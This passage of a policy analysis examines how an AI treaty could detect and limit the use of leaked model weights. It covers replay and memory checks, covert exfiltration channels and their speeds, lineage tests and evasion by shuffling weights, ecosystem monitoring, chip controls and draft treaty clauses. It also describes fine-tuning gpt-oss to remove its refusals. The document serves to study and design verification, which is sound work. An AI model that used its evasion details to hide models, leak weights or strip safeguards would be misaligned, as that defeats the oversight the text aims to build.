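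Exact replay can help reveal unrecorded requests, because rounding errors depend on how many requests a chip processed together. If an operator ran an unrecorded request alongside recorded ones, the recorded answers might no longer match the replay. In Cankaya's experiments, however, group size stopped affecting how a model read its input once the input exceeded about 4,000 tokens. Software that gives the same answer for any group size removes this evidence entirely. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between easier replay and better evidence of hidden requests.

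The verifier can also check memory for hidden models, since a large one would take up hundreds of gigabytes. It could fill all supposedly free memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces under a tight deadline. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, whereas fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If a hidden model occupied the space, the server would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere and answer late, or else answer wrongly. But filling a unit's memory would interrupt its work for tens of minutes, and nobody seems to have shown that a network probe can identify which server an answer came from.

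An operator that escaped these checks would still have to get its results out. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on a power line, below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, a 500 GB model would take 127 years to send. A public leak weakens this protection, because anyone with the original weights needs only the changes made to them. Some fine-tuning methods store these changes in a small separate file, and a 100 MB file would take about nine days to send. The same channel could carry more than a million words of text a day, so the speed limit would hardly restrict secret inference.

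### Recognising an altered model

The permitted list identifies each file by its hash, which changes if the file changes at all. This is often enough for enforcement, because running an unlisted file breaks the rule wherever the file came from. To avoid false alarms over harmless conversions, the verifier can convert a public model to the common number formats itself and add those versions to the list.

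The parties sometimes need to know whether one model was derived from another. An operator may submit a model for the list and claim that it is new, or inspectors may find an unlisted model and suspect that it descends from stolen weights. Enforcing a cap on the total training of a model and its descendants would also require knowing which models are related. Lineage tests are meant to establish this by comparing two models' weights or answers.

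*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights to determine whether the models are related. Training starts from random numbers, so a model's internal units end up in an arbitrary order, which fine-tuning largely preserves. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. In unrelated models, the orders would match only by chance, and the test calculates the exact probability of such a match. The parties can therefore set the false-alarm rate, for example at one in a million.

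Among 210 pairs from 21 models, the test identified all 69 related pairs. For each of these, the calculated probability of a coincidence was too small for the computer to represent. The test confirmed that miqu, the leaked Mistral model, descends from Meta's Llama 2. It still worked on a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The MIRI draft's cap would allow a far smaller addition to a large model, so honest fine-tuning within the cap should leave a leaked model's origin easy to recognise.

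Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its internal units, which defeats this test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases, which compares two sets of weights that an evader would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. It still recognised a model after they retrained individual layers from scratch, one at a time, though retraining many layers at once would be a harder challenge. The test has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were close to what chance would predict.

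Both tests need the suspect model's weights, which inspectors can demand in a declared data centre but not from an online service elsewhere. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The test gives the same random prompts to the suspect, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect's next token matches the parent's more often than it matches those of the unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, the largest with 4 billion weights, the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were real.

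So between 5% and 10% of the accusations were wrong. The share would probably be higher in treaty verification, where most of the models tested may be unrelated to the leaked one. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance and that models trained on similar data may agree by coincidence. Their results assume that nobody is trying to deceive the test. *Stemma* (2026), a later method, makes the same assumption. It needs only text from the suspect model, but it also needs the original model's probabilities for each next token, which inspectors could compute from public weights. Answer-based tests can help inspectors decide which models to examine, but they are weak grounds for accusing a state.

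Comparing weights cannot detect distillation. The new model starts from its own random weights and copies only the teacher's behaviour, so Zhu and colleagues define the two models as independent. The models may give similar answers, but it is hard to tell whether distillation or similar training data is the cause. In a declared data centre, the training data is better evidence, because it would contain the teacher's answers.

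### What stays hard

If the permitted models are public, the verifier can also act as an ordinary customer. It sends its own questions, asks for the most likely token at every step, and replays the answers on its own machines. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in a small study of companies that run Llama 3.1 8B. The method requires no secured room and no user data. But an operator that recognised the test questions could send them to the permitted model and all other questions to a different one, so the method can support random sampling but not replace it.

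Random sampling means the verifier's equipment in the secured room has to read real users' conversations. Even a yes-or-no result can leak secrets, because a device rigged to fail reveals one bit with each failure, so Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many faults to tolerate. Every additional room gives the verifier another chance to spy. Fewer, shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the data would then have to leave the operator's site.

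Zero-knowledge proofs could make the room unnecessary, because they let an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without showing the private inputs. For a model with 13 billion weights, one proof takes about 803 seconds on one chip. Ong and colleagues assume a separate proof for each token and conclude that a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. Cankaya assumes one proof for each finished request, because a model can process a complete text in a single pass. On that basis, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out with 95% confidence that more than 0.028% of requests involve violations. However, the proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't yet reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

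The cost of the whole system is uncertain. Cankaya thinks operators and governments would accept it if it cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. Replay would use little of that budget. The taps, guards and shielding are harder to price, partly because little public information exists on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre.

These checks may not be possible at military sites. A government that would let foreign inspectors count its chips might still refuse to let their equipment read its military's prompts, even in a sealed room. If the agreement exempts military sites, a leaked model could run there undetected. An exempt site with 1,000 H100s could hold 125 copies of a trillion-weight model, at eight chips per copy. The parties could limit the number of chips at exempt sites and verify the limit with cameras and seals, which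 would cap the number of copies without revealing what they were doing.

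## Looking for use outside declared data centres

Checks inside declared data centres can't detect use elsewhere. A leaked model may be running on rented servers, on smuggled chips in a warehouse or on a gaming card in someone's flat, and no instrument can monitor all these places. But most use leaves traces in somebody's records, and ecosystem-wide monitoring means gathering those traces from many separate sources. A government that wants to rely on this monitoring needs to know who holds each kind of data and what it would take to get access.

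| Source | Who holds the data | What it can reveal | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity checks and usage records | Cloud providers | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Privately owned chips and, usually, which model is running | A law in the provider's country |
| Model-hosting sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Who uploaded a copy, and how often people download it | Private transfers, and what anyone does with the file | Public counts, or a legal request for account records |
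| Chip resale | Dealers, customs offices, banks | Someone assembling a cluster | Cash sales and most gaming cards | Trade, tax and bank records |
| Electricity data | Power companies | Large, constant loads | Small sites, and sites with their own generators | The power company's cooperation |
| Incident reports and attack traces | Victims, security firms, AI developers | That someone is using AI to do harm, and how | Quiet uses and, often, which model it was | Voluntary or compulsory reporting |
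| Economic or military effects | Statistics offices, companies, armed forces | Abilities that a state's declared models don't explain | Use that is small or secret | Mostly public information |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The people involved | Orders, purposes and locations | Small, loyal teams | Safe channels and, for interviews, the state's consent |
| National intelligence | Each state's agencies | Potentially any of the above | Unknown | None from the target, but outsiders can't check the findings |

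### Cloud providers

A cloud provider knows which account rented which chips, for how long, and how the customer paid, but it doesn't normally inspect the model the customer loads. An identity check, which banks call "know your customer", ties the account to a real person or company, so investigators have someone to question and a banned customer can't simply return under a new name.

Few rules yet require companies that rent out computing to check who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but no final version appears to have taken effect. The department's export rule of November 2026 covers remote access only above about 750 H100 chips. At eight chips per copy, a customer just below that threshold could run 93 copies of a trillion-weight model. Of eight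 treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include customer identity checks for companies that rent out computing.

An agreement between the United States and China would reach many cloud providers. Gomes cites a count of 49 public cloud regions with AI-capable chips in those two countries and 52 in the rest of the world, though this is only a rough guide because regions differ greatly in size. Someone avoiding the checks could rent elsewhere, spread the work over many accounts, or not rent at all. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company keeps a record.

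Developers that run their own models see much more of how they are used than a company that rents out chips, because every question passes through the developers' systems. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. A developer can't see how a leaked copy is used in this way. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests using abuse of closed models as an indirect guide, on the assumption that people may be attempting the same things with downloaded weights. Monitors can therefore use threat reports to learn which kinds of misuse to look for, but not to identify anyone who uses a leaked copy.

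### Counting copies

Hosting sites are the easiest place to watch a public leak spread. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, which together had more than three billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. It also counts derivatives, which are new versions of an existing model, using a tag that names the parent model.

That method relies on uploaders to add the tag, so someone who uploads an altered copy of stolen weights can avoid being counted by leaving it out. The count also excludes re-uploads prepared for local use, presumably because they would far outnumber the genuinely new versions. That is sensible for a study of who builds on whose models, but a monitor looking for a leaked model would want those files most of all, because people run them at home.

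Hugging Face's internal download figures leave out duplicates and are more precise than its public counts, so a government that needed to know how widely a leaked file had been downloaded would do better to ask the company than to collect the public numbers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used this internal data, which goes back to June 2020, and joined it to a family tree of models.

Even an exact download count measures only interest in a model. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) points out that a model can attract many downloads without appearing in any public application. Someone may download a file ten times and never run it, or download it once and copy it to a hundred machines. Download data from the first few days is probably the most useful, because it may show who posted the file and which accounts downloaded it before it spread.

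Developers can also ask hosts to remove copies, with modest results so far. In March 2023, Meta filed a copyright complaint against a GitHub page with a script for downloading LLaMA, and GitHub took the page down the next day. By then the weights were circulating on BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to each other and no company could remove them. When miqu appeared in 2024, Mistral's chief executive didn't demand its removal and joked that the uploader might consider giving credit. Takedowns make a leaked model harder for casual users to find, but they do little against a state or a determined criminal and may push the remaining copies to places where nobody counts them.

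A developer can build an identifying mark into a model before any leak, either as a pattern in its answers or as a fingerprint that survives in altered versions. According to the *Framework*, both are harder to sustain once outsiders hold the weights, because further training can often remove the mark.

### Chips, electricity and visible effects

Someone who wants to run a leaked model privately has to get chips. Dealers, customs offices and banks may notice a new company that buys second-hand servers in batches. Governments can also run sting operations, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests as a way to catch chip owners who are willing to sell or rent to covert projects. This tactic doesn't depend on a project's size or power use, and it could make sellers wary of unknown buyers. But a buyer who needs only eight chips, or a few gaming cards, looks much like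 any other customer.

Power companies can search their records for sites with a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings don't use power this way, but data centres do, as do telephone exchanges, large cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, enough to power roughly ten million H100s. A state could hide many chips among loads like these. Foreign monitors would also need the state's permission to see the records.

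An undeclared data centre could occupy an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers this a much easier disguise than a site under the sea, because the equipment arrives in normal shipments and the staff attract no attention. Such a site may be easier to detect once it is running, but few people would have had reason to notice its construction.

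Monitors can also look at what the model does. If criminals use it in an attack, the victims and the security firms they hire may find programs, messages or logs that point to an AI system, but it's much harder to tell which one. Companies can label what their hosted models produce, but someone running a copy privately can switch the labels off. Scher and Thiergart recommend shared, anonymous channels for reporting AI incidents, which would at least let investigators in different countries notice that they were seeing the same methods.

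Scher and Thiergart suggest detecting use by a whole state through its economic effects. They expect governments to deploy powerful AI widely because it would bring large benefits, which should show up in financial data, scientific studies and public discussion. They rate this as highly feasible within one or two years. The method seems better suited to a model far ahead of all others than to most leaked models. If the best public models are only months behind, a country that uses a stolen model will look much like one that uses the public models well. A secret project that keeps its results inside a ministry may have no visible effect. Military effects are also ambiguous, because an army that suddenly plans cyberattacks faster may have stolen a model, trained its own, or hired better people.

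### People who know

Human sources can reveal information that meters don't record, such as who gave an order and why. Of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose, the three that rely on people have precedents and need no new technology. How well they work is less clear, since whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and interviews can fail if the interviewees lie well.

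A leak makes violations less likely to be reported by insiders, because using a finished model takes fewer people than building one. For example, if everyone who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a programme with 300 such people would have about a 95% chance of being exposed within the year, while a team of five would have about a 5% chance.

Governments can try to make each person more likely to talk. Scher and Thiergart propose asylum for whistleblowers, reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews on neutral ground. Scher and colleagues think staff may come forward because they themselves fear the technology. They also consider rewards, but note that a state may see these as paying its citizens to defect. That objection will probably come up in any negotiation, since each government would be asked to protect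 people who inform on it.

Intelligence agencies can search for covert AI projects without the host state's consent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a search that starts from the people and organisations most likely to join such a project, then uses informants and intercepted communications, much as agencies have looked for secret weapons programmes. According to the paper, AI research would probably be harder to find, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. Running a stolen model may need even fewer. Even so, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would rely mainly on the parties for key intelligence. The draft also envisages surveillance of states that haven't signed, where inspectors have no rights and other sources are scarce.

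### A monitoring network

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose combining several of these sources in a Global AI Monitoring Network. Their post appeared in June 2026 on the blog of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, after a two-day research event with arms control specialists and students. The network would be the first layer of a new treaty organisation and would continuously collect data on power grids and semiconductor exports, patterns in requests to cloud services, and voluntary usage reports from companies. The second layer would be on-site inspections, both routine visits to the largest sites and visits in response to anomalies or a state's request. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically.

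The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. International inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The organisation that watches for nuclear tests, for instance, has a network of 337 facilities. Ten clauses forbid interference with a state's own satellites and listening equipment and seven forbid concealment from them, but all seventeen are in treaties between two states. An AI treaty with many members that protected such monitoring would be the first of its kind.

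These figures support continuous monitoring in general, but give little indication of whether this network would find a leaked model. A running model produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, which travel thousands of kilometres. Power and export data mainly pick up large sites, cloud usage patterns cover only people who use clouds, and voluntary reports come only from companies willing to make them. The network therefore looks more useful against a covert training programme than against small-scale use of stolen weights.

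Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other ways in which AI differs from weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. Methods would need revising every 6 to 24 months. Staffing is also a problem, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

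### Judging a state as a whole

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long drawn conclusions from incomplete evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how its analysts compare three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. About once a year, they use this comparison to reach a conclusion about the state's entire nuclear programme.

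Suppose a state declares 50,000 chips and inspectors count 50,000, but customs data suggest that 70,000 entered the country. A power company's annual report also mentions a large new customer in a town with no declared data centre. The extra chips could have been re-exported, and the customer could be a cold store, but the two findings together give the other parties good reason to ask about that town.

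Krawec examines 24 of the agency's tools and thinks the database of public information is among the easiest to copy. The agency's software searches for relevant news, publications and social media posts, adds new items twice a day, and ranks them by likely importance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries for the countries they cover. An independent group could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments. After a leak, it could also record new uploads of the model, altered versions and reported incidents. Krawec accepts coverage would be incomplete. He gives voluntary reports by developers a middling rating, and compulsory lists of hardware a low one because no organisation yet has the power to demand such lists.

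The method works less well for leaked weights than for chips. The agency can compare a state's declared uranium with measurements of the material, and a shortfall means that some of it has gone elsewhere. Copying weights leaves the original file in place, so it creates no such shortfall.

### Why most alarms would be false

Weak signs are also hard to use because violators are rare. Suppose 10,000 clusters in the world could run a leaked model, and 10 of them are running it in breach of an agreement. If a source flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other clusters, it will catch 9 violators and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 will be real.

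A second source with the same error rates changes this greatly if its mistakes are independent, meaning that it is no more likely to flag an innocent cluster that the first source flagged than any other innocent cluster.

| When monitors raise an alarm | Violators flagged | Innocent clusters flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source flags the cluster | 9 | 100 | 8% |
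| Both flag it, with independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Both flag it, but half of the first source's false alarms recur | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Both flag it, but the second always repeats the first | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Either flags it, with independent errors | 9.9 | 199 | 5% |

Requiring evidence from both sources means missing one more violator, on average, but it removes nearly all the false alarms. Most of this benefit disappears if the sources share a cause of error. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, so power records and infrared satellite images will often be wrong about the same building. Similarly, reports from two intelligence agencies count as only one source if both rely on the same informant. A sales record and a whistleblower make a better pair, because they would probably be wrong for different reasons.

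Weaker signs can still add up, but it takes several of them. A sign that appears at 40% of violating clusters and 10% of innocent ones multiplies the odds of a violation by four. The odds start at 1 to 999, so five independent signs of this strength at the same cluster bring them to about even. Even odds might justify a visit, but they are a poor basis for accusing a government.

A hundred false alarms aren't necessarily too many. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, so an AI inspectorate of similar size could visit every flagged cluster if the host states let it in. But if the monitors had to search a million offices, workshops and homes that could each hold a few chips, the same source would produce about 10,000 false alarms, too many for it to visit. The error rates in this example are also invented, and probably generous. Nobody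 appears to have published measured rates for detecting the use of a leaked model.

### Chips that refuse a model

The parties could rely on controls in nearly all AI chips instead of searching for use. These controls would block a forbidden model from running or report that someone had run it, and they are the only method in Scher and Thiergart that still works after a leak.

The effect of this depends on the share of chips it reaches. The table uses Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips and assumes that each copy of the model runs on eight chips.

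| Share of chips with working controls | Chips without them | Copies they could run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,010,000 | 126,000 |
| 99% | 202,000 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,200 | 2,500 |

These are upper limits, but even controls that cover 99% of chips could leave enough chips for a large secret programme, and more than enough for a harm that needs only one copy of the model.

Old chips are a large part of the remainder. Engineers might fit them with a secure processor in a tamper-proof case, and Scher and Thiergart think one such design could be ready in under two years. But engineers have to find a chip before they can refit it, so chips missing from the register would mostly escape these controls too.

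A chip also has to recognise the forbidden model. A list of banned hashes fails as soon as the user changes one weight, so the chip or an attached device would have to run a lineage test on everything users load. A list of permitted models avoids both problems, but anyone who adapts a model for a legitimate purpose must have it approved first. Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. The controls would also have to detect a model disguised as another calculation, such as a physics simulation.

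Scher and Thiergart doubt that any authority could cover all consumer hardware, so it would remain outside the controls. The controls would therefore probably not prevent the use of a leaked model that runs acceptably on a gaming card. For a larger model, controls on data-centre chips could still hinder a state that wanted to run thousands of copies.

### Privacy, power and open models

Nearly every source in this section would reveal information about people who have done nothing wrong. Cloud accounts, download histories and electricity bills show a lot about a person or a business, and in the example above about 100 innocent owners would come under suspicion. Some proposed methods are even more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests researching lie detection for use on high-risk researchers and on officials. Baker and colleagues also mention lie detection but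 warn that governments could abuse it.

Baker and colleagues accept that badly designed verification could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They would use methods that protect confidential data and would leave smaller-scale computing unmonitored, but the second safeguard would also exempt many uses of leaked weights. The parties have to choose how much small-scale use to leave unmonitored for the sake of privacy, and no currently foreseeable technical improvement would remove the need to choose.

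Whoever decides which programs a chip may not run can use chip controls to block a dangerous model, but also a competitor's product or a program that dissidents use. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This would make it harder for one government to misuse the controls against another, but it would protect citizens less if the governments agreed with each other.

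Searching for undeclared use can also harm legitimate uses of open models. The *Framework* lists many benefits of published weights. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, researchers can study how a model works internally, defenders can adapt one to look for flaws in their own systems, and communities can train it in languages that large companies neglect. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the *Framework*, develops open models and so has an interest in the matter, but these uses are real. Several of them depend on running models privately and locally, which a monitor would find suspicious.

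Gomes argues that restrictions may also backfire: if governments limit access without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines, where oversight is weakest. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Chip smuggling shows that buyers evade controls. A Gartner survey found that 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, but this is weaker evidence because most of those tools are hosted services whose operators can see the use. Neither source measures what people would do if cloud providers began checking which models their customers run.

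Governments could soften this effect by pairing restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, which would give legitimate users a reason to stay where oversight exists. Gomes prefers to leave weights open and put the safeguards in hardware. That plan has the same difficulties as chip controls, and Gomes acknowledges the problems of older hardware and civil liberties. Developers could also take more care before publishing weights. For GLM-5.3, trusted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the full weights were released only after safety evaluations. This process can keep a dangerous model from being published, but it doesn't prevent theft.

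Monitors could reduce the harm by concentrating on large undeclared clusters, model versions altered for a harmful purpose, and people already linked to an incident, rather than treating possession of published weights as suspicious in itself. They would miss some violations that a wider search would find, but they would investigate far fewer innocent users.

### From use to breach

Evidence that someone is using a leaked model isn't enough to show that a state has broken an agreement. An accuser would also have to establish where the chips are, who controls them, what they computed, and that the agreement forbids that computation. The MIRI draft, for example, mostly allows people to run existing models, so a government could admit to using a leaked one and still comply.

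How the weights got out also affects what the evidence proves. If a state has secretly stolen a model and nobody else but the owner has the weights, reliably detecting the model outside the owner's data centres is strong evidence of theft, and the main question is who stole it. Once the weights are public, the same detection proves almost nothing about a government's involvement. The user could be a company, a student, a criminal or another country's intelligence service renting a local server. The parties would then need evidence of state involvement, such as an order, a payment or a government employee at the site. Only human sources or an inspection are likely to supply it.

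Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, without another country's cooperation, states can use satellites and intelligence to learn the broad outline of its activity, such as its investment in chips and power. These methods don't reliably reveal what the chips compute, so proving a forbidden computation usually requires the accused state to take part.

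Intelligence that identifies a violator may be impossible to use in public, because publishing it could expose the source. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such evidence hard to verify, and a state that receives only a summary from a rival has reason to doubt it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. A secretariat that depends on its members for intelligence only partly avoids this problem, unless it can confirm what they supply with its own data.

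Finding nothing is weak evidence too. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is secretly running a stolen model, and its monitoring would have a 30% chance of detecting this within a year, then a year without any sign should lower its estimate only to 41%. If the use is small enough that the chance of detection is 5%, the estimate should fall only to 49%.

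## Clauses to agree before any weights are lost

Monitoring may miss a stolen model for years, so the parties can't wait for proof of a theft before they decide what the agreement will require after one. They will also find it easier to agree beforehand, when no government knows whether it will be the victim, the thief or a bystander. After a loss, one party may want stricter limits at once while another benefits from delay.

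The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers text to build on, but none of its fifteen articles mentions stolen or leaked weights. An appendix does recommend better security for AI projects as a step governments could take now.

### Saying which models count

The MIRI draft defines chips, clusters and training runs in detail, but it never defines a particular model or its descendants. Its post-training cap covers a leaked model, but not a new model distilled from it. The draft would apparently treat the training of a distilled model as an ordinary run, with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²³. Someone with a leaked model could therefore spend ten times as much computation on copying its abilities into a new model as on improving the original. A broader definition could close this gap:

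> A "controlled model" is any model on the list in the annex, including a model made before this agreement. The term covers every copy, in any number format or compressed form, and every model made by training, merging or editing a controlled model's weights. It also covers any model trained on a controlled model's answers in order to reproduce its listed abilities. The term applies however the holder obtained the weights.

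The part about distillation is a rule based on purpose, and its nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II of the Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. A new poison is therefore illegal as soon as someone makes it for use as a weapon. The Convention's lists of chemicals mainly determine what states must declare and inspectors must check. The parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only in 2019, the year after the poisoning in Salisbury, but the general rule already covered them.

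A similar rule would suit AI, because a list of files is out of date as soon as somebody changes one weight. But inspectors could not judge purpose by quantity, as they can with chemicals. A state that holds tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients, and has no factory that needs them, reveals its purpose, whereas a hospital and a weapons programme could hold the same 500 GB file. Inspectors would have to infer the purpose from how many chips run the model or what people ask it, and they can seldom see either outside declared data centres.

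Article II of the MIRI draft removes the need to prove intent. AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Negotiators could write a similar presumption for anyone who runs a controlled model on a large undeclared cluster, but it would be plainly unfair to apply it to everyone who has downloaded a public file.

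Distillation would remain the hardest part to enforce. Comparing weights doesn't reveal it, and a developer who collects text from the internet may train on a controlled model's answers without knowing it. The words "in order to" protect that developer by limiting the clause to intentional distillation, but they also let a dishonest developer claim that the distillation was accidental.

### Guarding the weights, and proving it

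The draft bars inspectors from taking data out of a training site and requires the technical body that employs them to maintain robust security, but no article requires a party to protect its own weights.

One combination of articles might create a new way for weights to leak. For any run above 10²² FLOP, a party must give the technical body copies of the model on request. Article X then requires that body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Article XIII says that parties will not gain access to models they didn't train, which is presumably what Scher and colleagues intend, but drafters should state outright that the duty to share information does not extend to weights.

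A duty to guard weights reassures the other parties only if they can check it, ideally without learning how to break in:

> Each party keeps the weights of its unpublished controlled models at registered sites and records every complete copy. All outgoing data passes through links with speeds that inspectors can verify, and guards search the people and equipment that leave. Inspectors may check the links, records and searches, but may not read the weights.

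The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) worked in much this way. Inspectors could not enter certain former missile plants, but they watched the gates, where they could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A limit on outgoing data does a similar job. At 125 KB a second, the speed that Scher and Thiergart used to illustrate limits between groups of chips, a 500 GB file would take 46 days to leave. But someone could carry the same file out on a pocket-sized drive, and a site that sends images or video to customers would need faster links.

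Checking security also carries a risk. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws on arms control research to argue that access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses for it to exploit later. A tour of a site's defences is an extreme case, because it shows inspectors exactly what a thief would want to know. Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party verify what inspectors collected and kept. He calls it conjecture whether this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Until someone shows that it can work, checks on gates and cables seem safer than audits of a developer's software.

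### Limiting what developers may publish

Article VIII of the draft forbids publishing prohibited research, but no article limits publishing weights. The appendix suggests only that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and on tests related to biological and similar weapons.

Such standards were missing in July 2025, when Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reviewed the rules in the main jurisdictions. They found that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose several levels of openness, each of which a developer would have to justify with a risk assessment and evidence of safety. An agreement could start with the highest level of risk:

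> No party may publish, or let anyone in its jurisdiction publish, the weights of a model that could substantially help a novice make a known biological weapon, or that exceeds any other ability limit in the annex. The developer must show that the model stays within these limits even after capable people have tried to remove its safeguards and improve it.

American export law is a loose precedent. It treated cryptography as a military article until 1996 and so restricted its private development and use. But this was a national rule, and a treaty would need most countries to adopt something similar.

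Licence terms are a poor substitute for a limit on publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open models to military use although the licence prohibited it. But a ban on publication can be defeated for everyone by a single developer in a country outside the agreement. A party to the agreement could also post the weights anonymously and call it a leak.

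### Testing a model as if it were already public

An ability limit means little if developers test only the version they plan to offer, with its safeguards in place. Under Article XIII of the draft, the technical body may require tests of models that come out of declared training. The article doesn't require testers to remove the safeguards first, and it doesn't cover an older model unless someone declares further training of it. A stricter clause would assume the worst from the start:

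> Before a developer deploys a controlled model or trains it further, assessors test it as if anyone could download it. They remove its safeguards, train it for each listed harm, give it the tools a capable attacker would have, and report their best result. The developer may not proceed if that result exceeds a limit in the annex.

OpenAI tried something close to this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked its own model. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical experts, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

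They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors deliberately inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions.

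They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than a DeepSeek R1 model with web access. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

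The released version is the wrong thing to test because its refusals can hide what the model is able to do. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the version with safeguards scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts, though it was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The study is an imperfect template for a treaty. OpenAI assessed its own product, and a rival government would want to repeat the work itself. The company also gave weight to how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues didn't put those models through the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. But every release in a long series could pass such a test if each were only slightly better than the last, so a treaty also needs a fixed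 limit.

Assessors would also need to use the MIRI draft's exception for safety evaluations, because a thief won't respect the draft's cap on post-training. Reaching that cap takes about 28,000 hours on an H100 at the speed the draft assumes. If an hour cost $2, the million dollars available to OpenAI's imagined attacker would buy 500,000 hours, roughly eighteen times the cap.

The main weakness of this kind of assessment is that it creates the model file the parties fear. OpenAI kept its altered models private. Under a treaty, assessors would have to do the work at an isolated site, and nobody can reliably prove afterwards that they have deleted a model.

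### Training models that leave less to steal

Developers can also try to make a model less useful to whoever ends up with it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, on the theory that an attacker will find it harder to add knowledge the model never had than to remove trained refusals.

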